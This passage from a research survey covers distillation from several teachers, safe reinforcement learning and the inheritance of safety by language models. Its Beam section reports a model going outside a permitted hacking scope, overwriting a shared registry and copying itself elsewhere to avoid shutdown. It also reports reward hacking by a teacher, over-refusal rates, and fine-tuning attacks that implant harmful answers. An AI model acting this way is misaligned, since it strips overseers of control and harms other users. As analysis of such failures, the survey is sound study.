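Another set of experiments used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try anything out. The two objectives were earning reward and staying close to the recorded actions. Averaged over nine control tasks, copying the data scored 339, linear scalarisation 666 and basic DiME 749. DiME scored higher than linear scalarisation on seven of the nine. Its largest gain was on turning an object with a finger, where it scored 885 compared with 515 for linear scalarisation, but it scored lower on inserting a peg, with 386 compared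 with 410. These figures use the best trade-off for each task, which would not be known in advance. On a second group of nine tasks, the two methods performed about equally overall, but a basic version of DiME did worse in the largest mazes, scoring 0.62 and 0.51 compared with 0.87 and 0.78.

In the experiments most relevant to distillation, the learner had a flawed teacher. For three tasks with the human figure, the teacher was a policy for standing up whose training had stopped halfway. The two objectives were the task reward and similarity to the teacher. The best fixed weight on similarity was 0.25 for the human-figure tasks and 0.5 for two tasks with a robotic hand. With an adjustable weight, which favoured imitation until the learner's expected reward passed a threshold, the learner did better than with full imitation on all five tasks and learned much faster than without a teacher.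 With linear scalarisation, none of the fixed weights on imitation did better than having no teacher on the three human-figure tasks, again because of the difference in scale.

Mishra and colleagues found the same danger when they used MO-MPO to add frozen teachers as extra objectives. A teacher that could only stand helped a learner start walking sooner, because the teacher could already get up. But the teacher never moved forward, so later in training some learners without it overtook those that had to stay close to it.

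Two teachers combined well when they didn't conflict. In one task, one teacher moved a point to a vertical line and another moved it to a horizontal line. A learner that followed both with equal strength went to where the lines cross, even with almost no reward of its own. In another task, a teacher for standing supervised the learner when the figure's head was low, and a teacher for walking took over when it was high. The learner joined the two behaviours smoothly and learned faster than it did without teachers.

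### Safety as a limit

Weights treat safety as something to trade against reward, but a designer may want a fixed limit on unsafe behaviour instead. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, train two agents for this purpose. The baseline agent maximises reward and ignores safety. The safe agent stays as close to the baseline as it can while keeping violations below a limit. It minimises

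D + λ(Γ − Q_I),

where D is the average squared difference between the two agents' actions, Q_I is a measure of how many future steps will be safe, and Γ is the required level. The multiplier λ starts at zero, so at first the safe agent simply imitates the baseline. It increases for as long as the safe agent falls short of the required level, until safety outweighs imitation.

In one test, a four-legged robot had to run along a track without crossing the edges or exceeding 1.5 metres per second. The baseline broke these rules on almost all 500 steps of an episode. The table compares the safe agent with four methods that train a single policy on reward and safety together.

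| Method | Return | Violations per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-agent | 898 | 1.77 | 0.5 million |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 915 | 2.65 | 10 million |
| PPO with a safety multiplier | 944 | 2.71 | 10 million |
| TRPO with a safety multiplier | 918 | 2.15 | 10 million |
| SAC with a safety multiplier | 450 | 2.12 | 6 million |

The limit allowed violations on 5 per cent of steps, or about 25 per episode, and every method stayed well below it. The advantage of imitation was faster learning. The other methods had returns between 330 and 571 after one million steps, but three of them eventually did slightly better than the safe agent.

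In the other, harder test, a robotic arm had to push a cube to a target with an obstacle in the way. The baseline was a frozen policy that took the shortest path. The safe agent reached the target without touching the obstacle about 80 per cent of the time. Two other safe-learning methods that began by copying the baseline stayed below 30 per cent, and a filter that corrected the baseline's actions one at a time reached about 50 per cent.

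In this design, the safe agent imitates the baseline, but not the reverse. When both agents are learning, a coin toss at each step decides which one acts, and both learn from the shared record. The safe agent inherited unsafe behaviour from the baseline early in training, but lost it because the simulator marked every violation. Nobody has such a signal for all the harmful things a language model might write.

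### Copying the safety policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the task policy copies the safety policy instead. The method, *dual policy iteration*, is for systems that face disturbances, such as a cart that keeps getting pushed. From some states, a bad enough disturbance will eventually cause a safety violation whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe region.

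The safety policy maximizes safety at the most dangerous future moment, assuming the worst disturbances. This also gives an estimate of the safe region, which grows as the safety policy improves. Inside the region, the task policy maximizes reward using only actions that keep the system there. Outside the region, it copies the safety policy, since pursuing reward is pointless if a violation is coming. Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the optimal ones when there are finitely many states and actions.

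The version they tested uses neural networks and does not literally copy. Instead, it adds the safety value to the task policy's objective with a multiplier that depends on the state. Training pushes this multiplier towards a large maximum outside the safe region, so that safety dominates there. They compared this version with other methods on balancing a pole, driving a car round a track and making a two-legged figure walk, and they report returns and violations as learning curves rather than exact figures. Only the full method and a weaker version of it kept within the safety limits both with and without disturbances, and the full method earned considerably more reward than the weaker one. Two established safe-learning methods kept within the limits only without disturbances. Methods that only added a safety bonus to the reward violated the limits heavily, even without disturbances. The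 test disturbances came from adversaries trained against the full method, which may have given it an advantage.

Here too, the task policy imitates the safety policy, but the safety policy never learns from the task policy. Dividing control between them requires knowing where the safe region ends. A developer who wanted a capability specialist to copy a safety specialist only on dangerous requests would need a similarly reliable way to recognise those requests.

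### A shared policy that teaches and restrains

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) gives each task i its own policy π_i and adds a shared policy π₀. Each task policy maximises its own reward, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, minus a penalty for differing from the shared policy (a multiple of KL(π_i ‖ π₀)). Training adjusts both policies in the penalty, so information flows in both directions between them.

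With the shared policy π₀ held fixed, the best specialist is proportional to π₀^ρ exp(βQ_i), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and β acts as an inverse temperature. This is nearly the same formula as in DiME, so each specialist is the shared policy tilted towards its own task. With the specialists held fixed, the best shared policy is their average, weighted by how often each one reaches the given state. The same KL term therefore makes the shared policy learn from the specialists and keeps the specialists close to it. The specialists never imitate each other directly, but what one learns can reach the others through the shared policy.

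The shared policy can also spread unhelpful behaviour. Teh and colleagues describe a case in which one task is easy and the others rarely give any reward. The specialist for the easy task finds its solution first, the shared policy absorbs it, and the other specialists move towards it before they have found any reward of their own. All the policies can end up solving the easy task, with too little variation in their actions to discover anything else. The bonus for varied choices is meant to prevent this. In three-dimensional navigation tasks, Distral learned faster, reached higher final scores and was less sensitive to its settings than training without the KL penalty.

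If one specialist were trained for safety and the other for capability, the average would depend heavily on which prompts each received. The shared policy would follow the safety specialist alone on harmful requests that only that specialist receives, and the capability specialist alone on mathematics problems that only it receives. It would mix their faults mainly on prompts that both receive. But the penalty would restrain the capability specialist only on its own prompts, so its behaviour on harmful requests would improve only if the training generalised. One of Distral's designs makes such generalisation more likely by building every specialist as the shared network plus a correction for its task.

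### When the experts disagree

*ComplexMimic* (Pan and Zhao, 2026) measured what happens when a student follows conflicting experts without a good rule for choosing between them. The student controls a simulated human body that must reproduce recorded human movements in cluttered rooms. One expert trained without furniture and learned to copy movements closely. The other trained in the furnished rooms, with a map of its surroundings and more freedom to depart from the recording, and learned to avoid collisions.

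Before distillation, Pan and Zhao ran the close-copying expert on every training movement in the furnished rooms. They used it as the teacher for the movements it completed, and used the collision-avoiding expert for the rest. They compared this rule with choosing a teacher at random for each movement, and with imitating the average of the two experts' actions. The table gives the percentage of test movements that the student completed while staying, on average, within half a metre of the recording.

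| Student's teacher | TRUMANS | LINGO | GIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assigned to the movement | 90.6 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
| Random expert | 87.4 | 65.4 | 52.0 |
| Average of both experts | 87.3 | 63.3 | 53.1 |
| Collision-avoiding expert only | 87.6 | 72.9 | 49.4 |
| Close-copying expert only | 84.7 | 70.1 | 50.1 |

The students trained on movements from TRUMANS and were tested in unfamiliar rooms from LINGO and GIMO. Assigning experts by their results worked best on all three datasets. On LINGO, mixing the experts carelessly was worse than using either one alone. Pan and Zhao do not report the spread across training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the nine- and eleven-point gaps on LINGO come from 8,220 test movements.

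Random choice and averaging gave similar results, as the formulas for two teachers would suggest. The student trains with reverse KL, and each expert's actions follow a bell-shaped distribution. If both distributions have the same width, their normalised geometric mean is another bell curve centred on the average action, so a student trained on each expert half the time has roughly the same target as one that imitates the average. That target can be bad for a moving body even when both experts are right. If one expert steps to the left of a table and the other to the right, the average action leads into the table. A language model chooses between separate tokens, which have no such midpoint, so careless mixing may do less damage when both teachers give some reply a reasonable probability.

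The student also trained on a reward for matching the recorded movements. Training it by imitation alone lowered its success to 83.0, 54.1 and 48.3 per cent on the three sets, below every variant in the table. Letting the student learn from the results of its own actions improved its success more than choosing the right expert did.

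## One student taught by an alignment specialist and a capability specialist

Pan and Zhao's simulated bodies did best when each movement was matched with the expert that handled it best. Developers of language models apply the same idea to prompts, sorting them by subject and giving each subject to the teacher trained for it. For Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, the company Reflection trained one teacher for coding and reasoning and another for safety, honesty and helpfulness, then trained a single student on both. This tests whether a student can learn from teachers with very different aims without taking on their faults, though it is not mutual distillation.

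### Beam's two teachers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the two models the agentic teacher and the alignment teacher. Both started from the same 501-billion-parameter checkpoint and went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), then reinforcement learning. The agentic teacher's training covered software engineering, command-line work, mathematics, science and web search. The alignment teacher's training covered following instructions, working from long documents, admitting ignorance, talking with users and handling harmful requests. When these aims conflict, Reflection ranks safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, then accuracy and instruction-following, then general helpfulness.

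About 58 per cent of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning examples came from data it shared with the agentic teacher, including code, science and terminal tasks. Reflection found that this overlap made the later distillation converge faster, which fits the evidence that students learn more easily from teachers that already favour many of the same tokens as they do. Only 1.6 per cent of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning examples concerned safety, and safety tasks had a weight of 5 per cent in its reinforcement learning. The alignment teacher is therefore a general assistant with some safety training.

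A frozen teacher can pass on any fault it still has when its training ends, so Reflection tried to remove faults beforehand. Tool-use tasks that required the alignment teacher to ask a simulated customer for missing details had led it to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection added two graders to the helpfulness reward, one that penalised unnecessary content and one that penalised withholding an answer, and the questions became less common.

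Another fault was that the teacher learned to hack its reward for factual answers. Reflection at first scored these answers on five levels that depended on how confident they were, and the teacher exploited a judge that inferred confidence from the wording. Reflection then switched to one point for a correct answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the teacher is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the agentic teacher's professional tasks, a separate judge looked for shortcuts and set the reward to zero when it found one.

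### Routing by subject

The student started from the same checkpoint as its teachers. Reflection first fine-tuned it on both teachers' examples and on responses sampled from the teachers. This did not bring the student up to their level, so Reflection then used on-policy distillation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that on-policy training takes extra work because the student must keep generating text and, for agentic tasks, acting in live environments.

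At each step of Beam's distillation, the student wrote eight responses to each of 512 prompts, and one teacher scored each response. The prompt's subject determined each teacher's chance of being chosen. The loss was reverse KL over the full vocabulary. Reflection used no outside reward, whereas one version of the method in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) adds a score for the whole answer.

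| Prompts | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, code, terminal tasks, search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, reasoning only | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, mixed | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction-following, long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, knowing when to decline a factual question, identity, safety | 0% | 100% |

*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) uses a stricter version of this scheme, in which a domain label assigns every prompt to exactly one of three teachers. The student and the teachers all come from Qwen3.5-9B.

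On prompts that Beam's teachers share, the student's ideal token probabilities are a normalised geometric mean of the teachers', weighted by the routing probabilities. Suppose that on a mixed tool-use task the agentic teacher opens with a clarifying question 2 per cent of the time and the alignment teacher 50 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the student would ask about 9 per cent of the time, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 21 per cent. The same effect could suppress refusals, but Reflection avoids this by never using the agentic teacher to supervise safety prompts.

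The full-vocabulary loss can teach refusals that a student never samples. This may matter more than usual here, because Beam's student samples only from its most likely tokens, which together hold 99 per cent of the probability. To limit computation, Reflection had the teacher send its internal state, which is much smaller than the full set of about 152,000 probabilities for each position, and the training program rebuilds the probabilities in blocks. Training took about as long as with sampled tokens.

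### The student compared with its teachers

The table gives some of the scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A dash means that Reflection reports no score for that teacher.

| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
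| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction-following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge index) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student scored higher than the agentic teacher on six of ten tests of coding, mathematics and science. Its largest loss was 3.2 points on DeepSWE, and its largest gain was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It also scored higher than the alignment teacher on all five tests that teacher was given. Many of the differences are small, and Reflection gives no margins of error for them. The nine-point gain on τ³ Banking is harder to attribute to chance. Both teachers supervised mixed tool use, which Reflection expected to need the agentic teacher's reasoning as well as the alignment teacher's attention to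 instructions. Reflection gives no score for the agentic teacher on τ³ Banking, so it is unclear whether the student did better than both.

The knowledge index gives the best evidence here on whether a student inherits a teacher's faults. It penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The agentic teacher scored 0.2, so its wrong answers nearly cancelled out its right ones, while the alignment teacher had learned to decline when unsure. The student learned only from the alignment teacher on these prompts and scored slightly higher than that teacher. It did not inherit the agentic teacher's weakness, even though that teacher supervised all its coding and science.

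Most other possible faults cannot be traced because only one teacher has a score. In particular, Reflection does not report how often the agentic teacher answers harmful requests.

### What happened to safety

Reflection measures safety with 1,500 human-written conversations on 15 kinds of harm. The model succeeds on a harmful request if it refuses or redirects the user to something safe, and on a harmless request about a sensitive subject if it answers or asks for clarification.

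Reinforcement learning raised the alignment teacher's success on harmful requests by 8.3 per cent in relative terms and lowered its success on harmless ones by 10.5 per cent. Distillation then partly reversed both changes, lowering success on harmful requests by 4.4 per cent and raising it on harmless ones by 9.9 per cent. Beam's final scores were 88.9 per cent on harmful requests and 81.5 per cent on harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before it, the scores on harmful and harmless requests were roughly 86 and 83 per cent before reinforcement learning, and 93 and 74 per cent after it.

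| Success rate | Alignment teacher before reinforcement learning | Alignment teacher after | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 86% | 93% | 88.9% |
| Harmless requests | 83% | 74% | 81.5% |

On these estimates, the student lost most of the over-refusal that reinforcement learning had added to the alignment teacher, but also more than half of the improvement on harmful requests. This is surprising because only the alignment teacher supervised safety prompts, so a student that copied it perfectly would have copied its over-refusal too.

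Training may have stopped before the student matched the teacher. Or the student may have learned from the agentic teacher to comply with requests in general, and carried this over to sensitive subjects. Routing separates the prompts, but both teachers still change the same weights. Reflection saw the same reversal repeatedly during development but reports no experiment that distinguishes these explanations. One such experiment would be to distill from the alignment teacher alone. If the student's refusals fell by just as much, the agentic teacher would not be the cause.

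In an early version of the test, increasing the alignment teacher's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, reduced over-refusal by 48.7 per cent and success on harmful requests by 3.1 per cent.

Beam still errs most often in borderline cases. It answered 87.7 per cent of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8 per cent of permissible ones in a grey area. It refused or redirected 94.7 per cent of clearly harmful requests and 83.4 per cent of harmful ones framed ambiguously or innocently. It refused 2.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, while twelve other open-weight models refused between 1.7 and 4.3 per cent. Its over-refusal therefore seems largely limited to sensitive subjects.

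Beam did less well as an agent than in conversation, where it had the highest success rate on harmful requests of all the models that Reflection compared. In one agent test, a simulated user began with a legitimate task and worked towards a harmful one over up to 15 turns. Beam took harmful steps in 14.5 per cent of these runs, and five of the twelve other models did better. When Reflection instead placed Beam at a fixed point just before an unsafe action, Beam never took the action, but seven of the other models also had perfect or near-perfect scores.

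Some of Beam's other failures look more like those of a capability specialist. The security company Gray Swan gave it tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In a hacking exercise, Beam stayed within the permitted scope in all five runs when it could succeed there, but went outside it in four of five runs when it could not. It also overwrote a software registry shared with other users in three of five runs when this was the only way to finish. In one of Reflection's own tests, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. In its reasoning, Beam usually acknowledged that this was not allowed. Reflection gives no results for either teacher on these tests, so Beam may have inherited this persistence from the agentic teacher or acquired it in some other way.

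### Split-braining

During training, a label determines which teacher supervises each prompt. Users' prompts have no label, but the student may have learned to recognise the kinds of prompt that each teacher supervised and to imitate that teacher on them. Reflection calls this *split-braining*. A split-brained student might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with the same request in a programming task.

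To test for split-braining, Reflection put difficult reasoning problems into conversational prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found no significant loss of performance, so the student did not need the usual style of prompt to reason well. But while building the test, Reflection found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment teacher. Reflection concludes that some features linked to the agentic teacher's prompts are "relatively deeply ingrained".

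This test, for which Reflection gives no figures, shows only that the agentic teacher's abilities survive in conversation. For safety, it matters more whether the alignment teacher's caution survives in agentic work. The ignored formatting requests suggest that it may not always. Beam's weaker safety results as an agent suggest the same, but those tests also used a more persistent adversary, which could explain the difference. A direct test would compare answers to the same harmful request made in a chat and in the middle of a coding job.

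Beam had some protection against split-braining because the alignment teacher's safety training included agentic tasks with dangerous tool calls and instructions hidden in retrieved text. If the developer could reliably recognise suspicious coding prompts, it could extend this protection by routing prompts by risk as well as by subject, so that the alignment teacher supervised the suspicious ones too.

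### A compromised task teacher

Reflection tried to make both of its teachers safe. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests routing with a teacher known to be unsafe. In its scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a safe chat model on a useful skill, such as turning questions into SQL database queries, and mixes in 1,500 harmful answers. The resulting model has the skill but also answers harmful requests. The task is to remove the harmful behaviour and keep the skill.

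Routing-based on-policy distillation (ROPD) uses the compromised model as the task teacher and the original model as the safety teacher. The student starts as a copy of the compromised model. It learns to match the compromised model's probabilities on SQL examples and the original model's on harmful prompts. The loss is forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens, with all other tokens lumped together. The algorithm as printed trains on stored examples and the student never generates text, so it is not on-policy despite its name.

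The table shows the results when the attack, the repair and the test all use the model's normal chat format. Harmful answers are given as a percentage of 700 harmful prompts that were not in the training data.

| Model | SQL score, compromised | SQL score, repaired | Harmful, compromised | Harmful, repaired | Harmful, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.611 | 0.626 | 62.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
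| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.696 | 0.696 | 61.6% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.693 | 0.689 | 63.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

The students kept the SQL skill and became about as safe as their safety teachers. On Llama-2, the best competing method, which corrects the model's internal representations, came fairly close. It had an SQL score of 0.582, and 3.1 per cent of its answers were harmful.

The repair was weaker when the prompt left out the markers that chat models expect around the user's message, which anyone who runs the model can do. In this minimal format, the repaired Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 19.7 per cent of the prompts, and the original Llama-2, its safety teacher, did so for 18.6 per cent. In the attacker's special format, the rate was 0.9 per cent for both. Guo and colleagues conclude that such repairs depend on the prompt. Their figures suggest a more specific explanation, because the student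 had almost the same failure rate as its safety teacher in all three formats, including the one where the teacher was weak.

Repairing the student in the wrong format was a more serious problem. When the attacker had used the chat format and the defender used the minimal one, the student still gave harmful answers to 35.6 per cent of chat-format prompts. Increasing the training data from 1,500 to 6,500 examples lowered this only to 26.0 per cent.

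Guo and colleagues replaced or removed the task teacher to see what each teacher contributed. In this experiment, they used the minimal format both to attack Llama-2 and to repair it.

| Teachers | SQL, minimal format | Harmful, minimal format | SQL, chat format | Harmful, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compromised model) | 0.603 | 62.7% | 0.600 | 26.6% |
| Safety and compromised task | 0.607 | 20.1% | 0.617 | 2.4% |
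| Safety and clean task | 0.692 | 25.3% | 0.667 | 2.4% |
| Safety only | 0.563 | 23.0% | 0.536 | 1.9% |

The student taught by the compromised task teacher was no less safe than the one taught by a clean task teacher, although the clean teacher led to better SQL scores. Differences of a few percentage points in the rate of harmful answers are probably not meaningful. In a separate experiment on Llama-2, the rate was 2.4 per cent with 1,500 training examples, 9.3 per cent with 3,250 and 1.8 per cent with 6,500, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

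This is encouraging for routing, but it only narrowly tests whether a fault can spread. The student started as a copy of the compromised task teacher, so it already had the fault. The two models also agreed exactly on SQL examples at first, so the task teacher had nothing new to teach. SQL supervision did not stop the safety teacher from removing the harmful behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether a clean student would pick up that behaviour from a compromised teacher's SQL supervision.

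### Safety from a weaker teacher

Guo and colleagues measured safety straight after the repair, but later fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a student can also learn to stay safe after later fine-tuning. Their teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages and adding refusals and educational articles. SafeLM's safety is unusually resistant to later fine-tuning, but the model is not very capable. After instruction training, it scores 26.6 per cent on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing would give 25 per cent.

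The main student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the same kind of model as SafeLM but with ordinary pretraining. It generates continuations of prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM scores them using reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens. This loss has a weight of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 goes to imitating ordinary chat and safety examples, which protects the student's general abilities without a second teacher.

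Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and measured its harmful answers to four sets of harmful requests. They measured capability before this fine-tuning, as average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | Harmful answers after | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with instruction and safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4 |
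| SmolLM2 with the same training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2 taught on-policy by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2 |
| SmolLM2 taught off-policy by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2 taught on-policy by a model with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1 |

All the models looked safe before the fine-tuning, and the differences appeared only in the later test. The student needed both the right teacher and on-policy training to keep much of its safety. The off-policy version also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. At harmful points in the student's own text, on-policy training lowered the probability of harmful words much more than off-policy training did.

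The student kept its general ability while learning from a teacher that had little. The ordinary chat examples explain only part of this. In a test with a larger student, Llama-3.2-3B, removing them lowered capability from 51.1 to 47.4, still far above SafeLM's 27.4. None of the four capability tests measures over-refusal, so the student may have become less helpful in ways these scores don't reflect.

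The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent under ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9 and 16.7 per cent. These models split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so the training program had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities.

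Harmful data in the later fine-tuning also eroded the student's advantage. On a separate set of unsafe questions, SmolLM2 gave harmful answers 21.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics alone, compared with 38.4 per cent for the version with ordinary safety training. When 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data were harmful, the figures were 51.0 and 57.4 per cent. At 20 per cent or more, the advantage was gone. The student had learned to behave like SafeLM but was easier to change, since SafeLM itself gave harmful answers only 23.2 per cent of the time at 20 per cent harmful data.

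Another experiment by Shang and colleagues suggests that distilling on one subject can sometimes pass on a teacher's weaknesses in others. They wanted a student, Zephyr-7B, to forget the hazardous biology it had seen in pretraining, so they distilled it on biology text from a teacher whose pretraining had included none. Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology was 31.3 per cent after distillation and barely rose with later fine-tuning. With a standard unlearning method, accuracy was 28.1 per cent at first but rose to 36.3 per cent after fine-tuning. However, the distilled student scored only 17.9 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 32.5 per cent with the standard method and 10.6 per cent for the teacher. The student may have picked up some of the teacher's weakness in mathematics from biology text, or the extra training may have damaged its mathematics in some other way.

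### A teacher that shows what to avoid

So far, each response has had one teacher, and the student has moved towards it. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) gives the student two teachers at once and moves it towards one and away from the other. The method aims to make a model obey prohibitions in a business's instructions, such as not revealing customers' personal data. The positive teacher is given the prohibition and a short reminder to obey it, and the negative teacher is given neither. Both teachers are copies of the same model, so any disagreement between them comes from this difference in input.

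DUET works in three steps. The student writes a response, and both teachers compute their probabilities at every position. The training program keeps the 10 per cent of positions where the teachers disagree most, along with the two tokens on either side of each. At these positions, it trains the student to match the positive teacher and to avoid tokens that the negative teacher prefers. A third part of the loss sets a target beyond the positive teacher,

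target(v) ∝ P(v) × [P(v) / N(v)]^γ,

where P and N are the positive and negative teachers' probabilities and γ controls the size of the extra step. This is a geometric mean in which the negative teacher has a negative weight. If the positive teacher refuses with probability 0.6 and the negative teacher with probability 0.2, then with γ = 0.5 the target refuses with probability 0.79.

The student can therefore become stricter than its teacher. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's refusal rate on prohibited requests rose from 41.5 per cent to 72.3 per cent, while the positive teacher refused 59.3 per cent. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the positive teacher alone reached 54.8 per cent. Removing the third part of the loss lowered DUET's result to 63.7 per cent, the largest drop from removing any one part. DUET's advantage over ordinary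 distillation was much smaller with Qwen3 models, where a 1.7-billion-parameter student refused 83.8 per cent with DUET and about 81 per cent with ordinary distillation.

A fourth term in the loss trains the student to match the positive teacher on legitimate requests. The Qwen2.5 student answered 93 of 100 such requests with this term and only 62 without it, while the positive teacher answered 89. The student's over-refusal without this term came from what the training emphasised, and a developer could not have predicted it by testing the teacher.

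The Qwen3 results show the reverse. The positive teacher answered only 46 of the 100 legitimate requests, mostly because it was reminded to obey the prohibition. Without that reminder, it answered 86. Yet Li and colleagues report that the 1.7-billion-parameter student answered 88, slightly more than before training. This is probably because the teacher scored answers the student had already begun, and may have favoured sensible continuations even where it would have refused at the start.

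## What two learners settle on when each imitates the other

When two learners imitate each other, each one's target changes as the other learns, whereas a frozen teacher provides a fixed target. The pair could agree on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Researchers studied such pairs long before large language models, at first with classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Whether the learners corrected or confirmed each other's errors depended on how different those errors were and whether the learners had other evidence about the right answer.

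### Co-training and independent errors

The idea goes back to *co-training*, a way of learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used it to recognise the home pages of university courses. One classifier received only the words on a page, and the other only the words in links to that page. Both started with the same 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four new pages it was most confident about, one as a course page and three as other pages. Both then trained on the enlarged set.

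| Classifier | Error with 12 labelled pages | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would have given an error of 22 per cent. The link classifier gained little, perhaps because links contain so few words.

Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training can turn a weak initial classifier into an arbitrarily accurate one. The proof requires that each set of words be enough on its own to classify a page, and that the two sets be independent once the correct label is known. If we know a page is a course page, for example, the words on it don't help us predict the words in its links.

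Independence matters because it makes one classifier's mistakes look like random noise to the other. Suppose half of all pages are course pages and the link classifier labels 60 per cent of each kind correctly. Then in any group of course pages that the page classifier can recognise by wording, about 60 per cent of the labels will be correct. With enough pages, the page classifier can learn the correct label from this majority and become much more accurate than the link classifier. But if one department writes unusual course pages and also uses unusual words in its links, the link classifier may mislabel nearly all of these pages, and the page classifier will learn to mislabel them too.

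Blum and Mitchell doubted that their independence condition was realistic. They also pointed out that, even when it holds, two classifiers that agree perfectly may both be right, both have every label reversed, both always answer yes, or both always answer no. Only the initial classifier's slight advantage over chance favours the first of these.

Later proofs relaxed the condition, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends the guarantee to views that are not independent. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, show that two different learning algorithms can teach each other even without separate views of the data, as long as they disagree enough. A learner can only help its peer on examples that it gets right and the peer gets wrong, and the two disagree on all of these. Their bound guarantees improvement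 if one learner's disagreement with earlier versions of the other exceeds the other's error rate by a large enough margin. Averaged over the rounds, that margin must be more than half the first learner's initial error rate.

As the learners teach each other, their disagreement and error rates level off, which explains why co-training stops helping after some rounds. If the learners always agree, each is in effect training on its own answers.

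### Imitation alone leads to an average

Two fully trained specialists might have only each other to learn from. *Optimization of the Asymptotic Property of Mutual Learning Involving an Integration Mechanism* (Hara and Yamada, 2007) solves a simple version of this case. Its learners are linear, meaning that each multiplies its inputs by a list of weights J and adds up the results. Both first learn from a teacher. They then continue without it, and at every step each learner adjusts its weights to bring its answer closer to the other's.

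If η₁ and η₂ are the learners' step sizes, these adjustments leave the combination η₂J₁ + η₁J₂ unchanged. As long as the steps are small enough for the learners to converge, they therefore meet at

J = (η₂J₁ + η₁J₂) / (η₁ + η₂),

where J₁ and J₂ are the weights they started with. With equal step sizes, this is the ordinary average. Otherwise, the learner that changes more slowly has more influence on the result.

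In one of Hara and Yamada's examples, the learners start with errors of 0.4 and 0.8 (half the average squared difference from the correct answer). By their formula, both learners end with an error of 0.30 if their step sizes are equal, or 0.27 if the worse learner's steps are twice as large. Both improve because their errors are uncorrelated and partly cancel out in the average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.62, the same formula would give a final error of 0.475 with equal step sizes, so the worse learner would still improve but the better one would get worse. With these starting errors and equal step sizes, imitation harms the better learner whenever the correlation is above about 0.35.

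A developer who knew which learner was better could protect it by making it update more slowly. But when one learner specializes in safety and the other in capability, which one is better depends on the prompt.

### Language models often share errors

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This was more common among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 97 per cent of the time.

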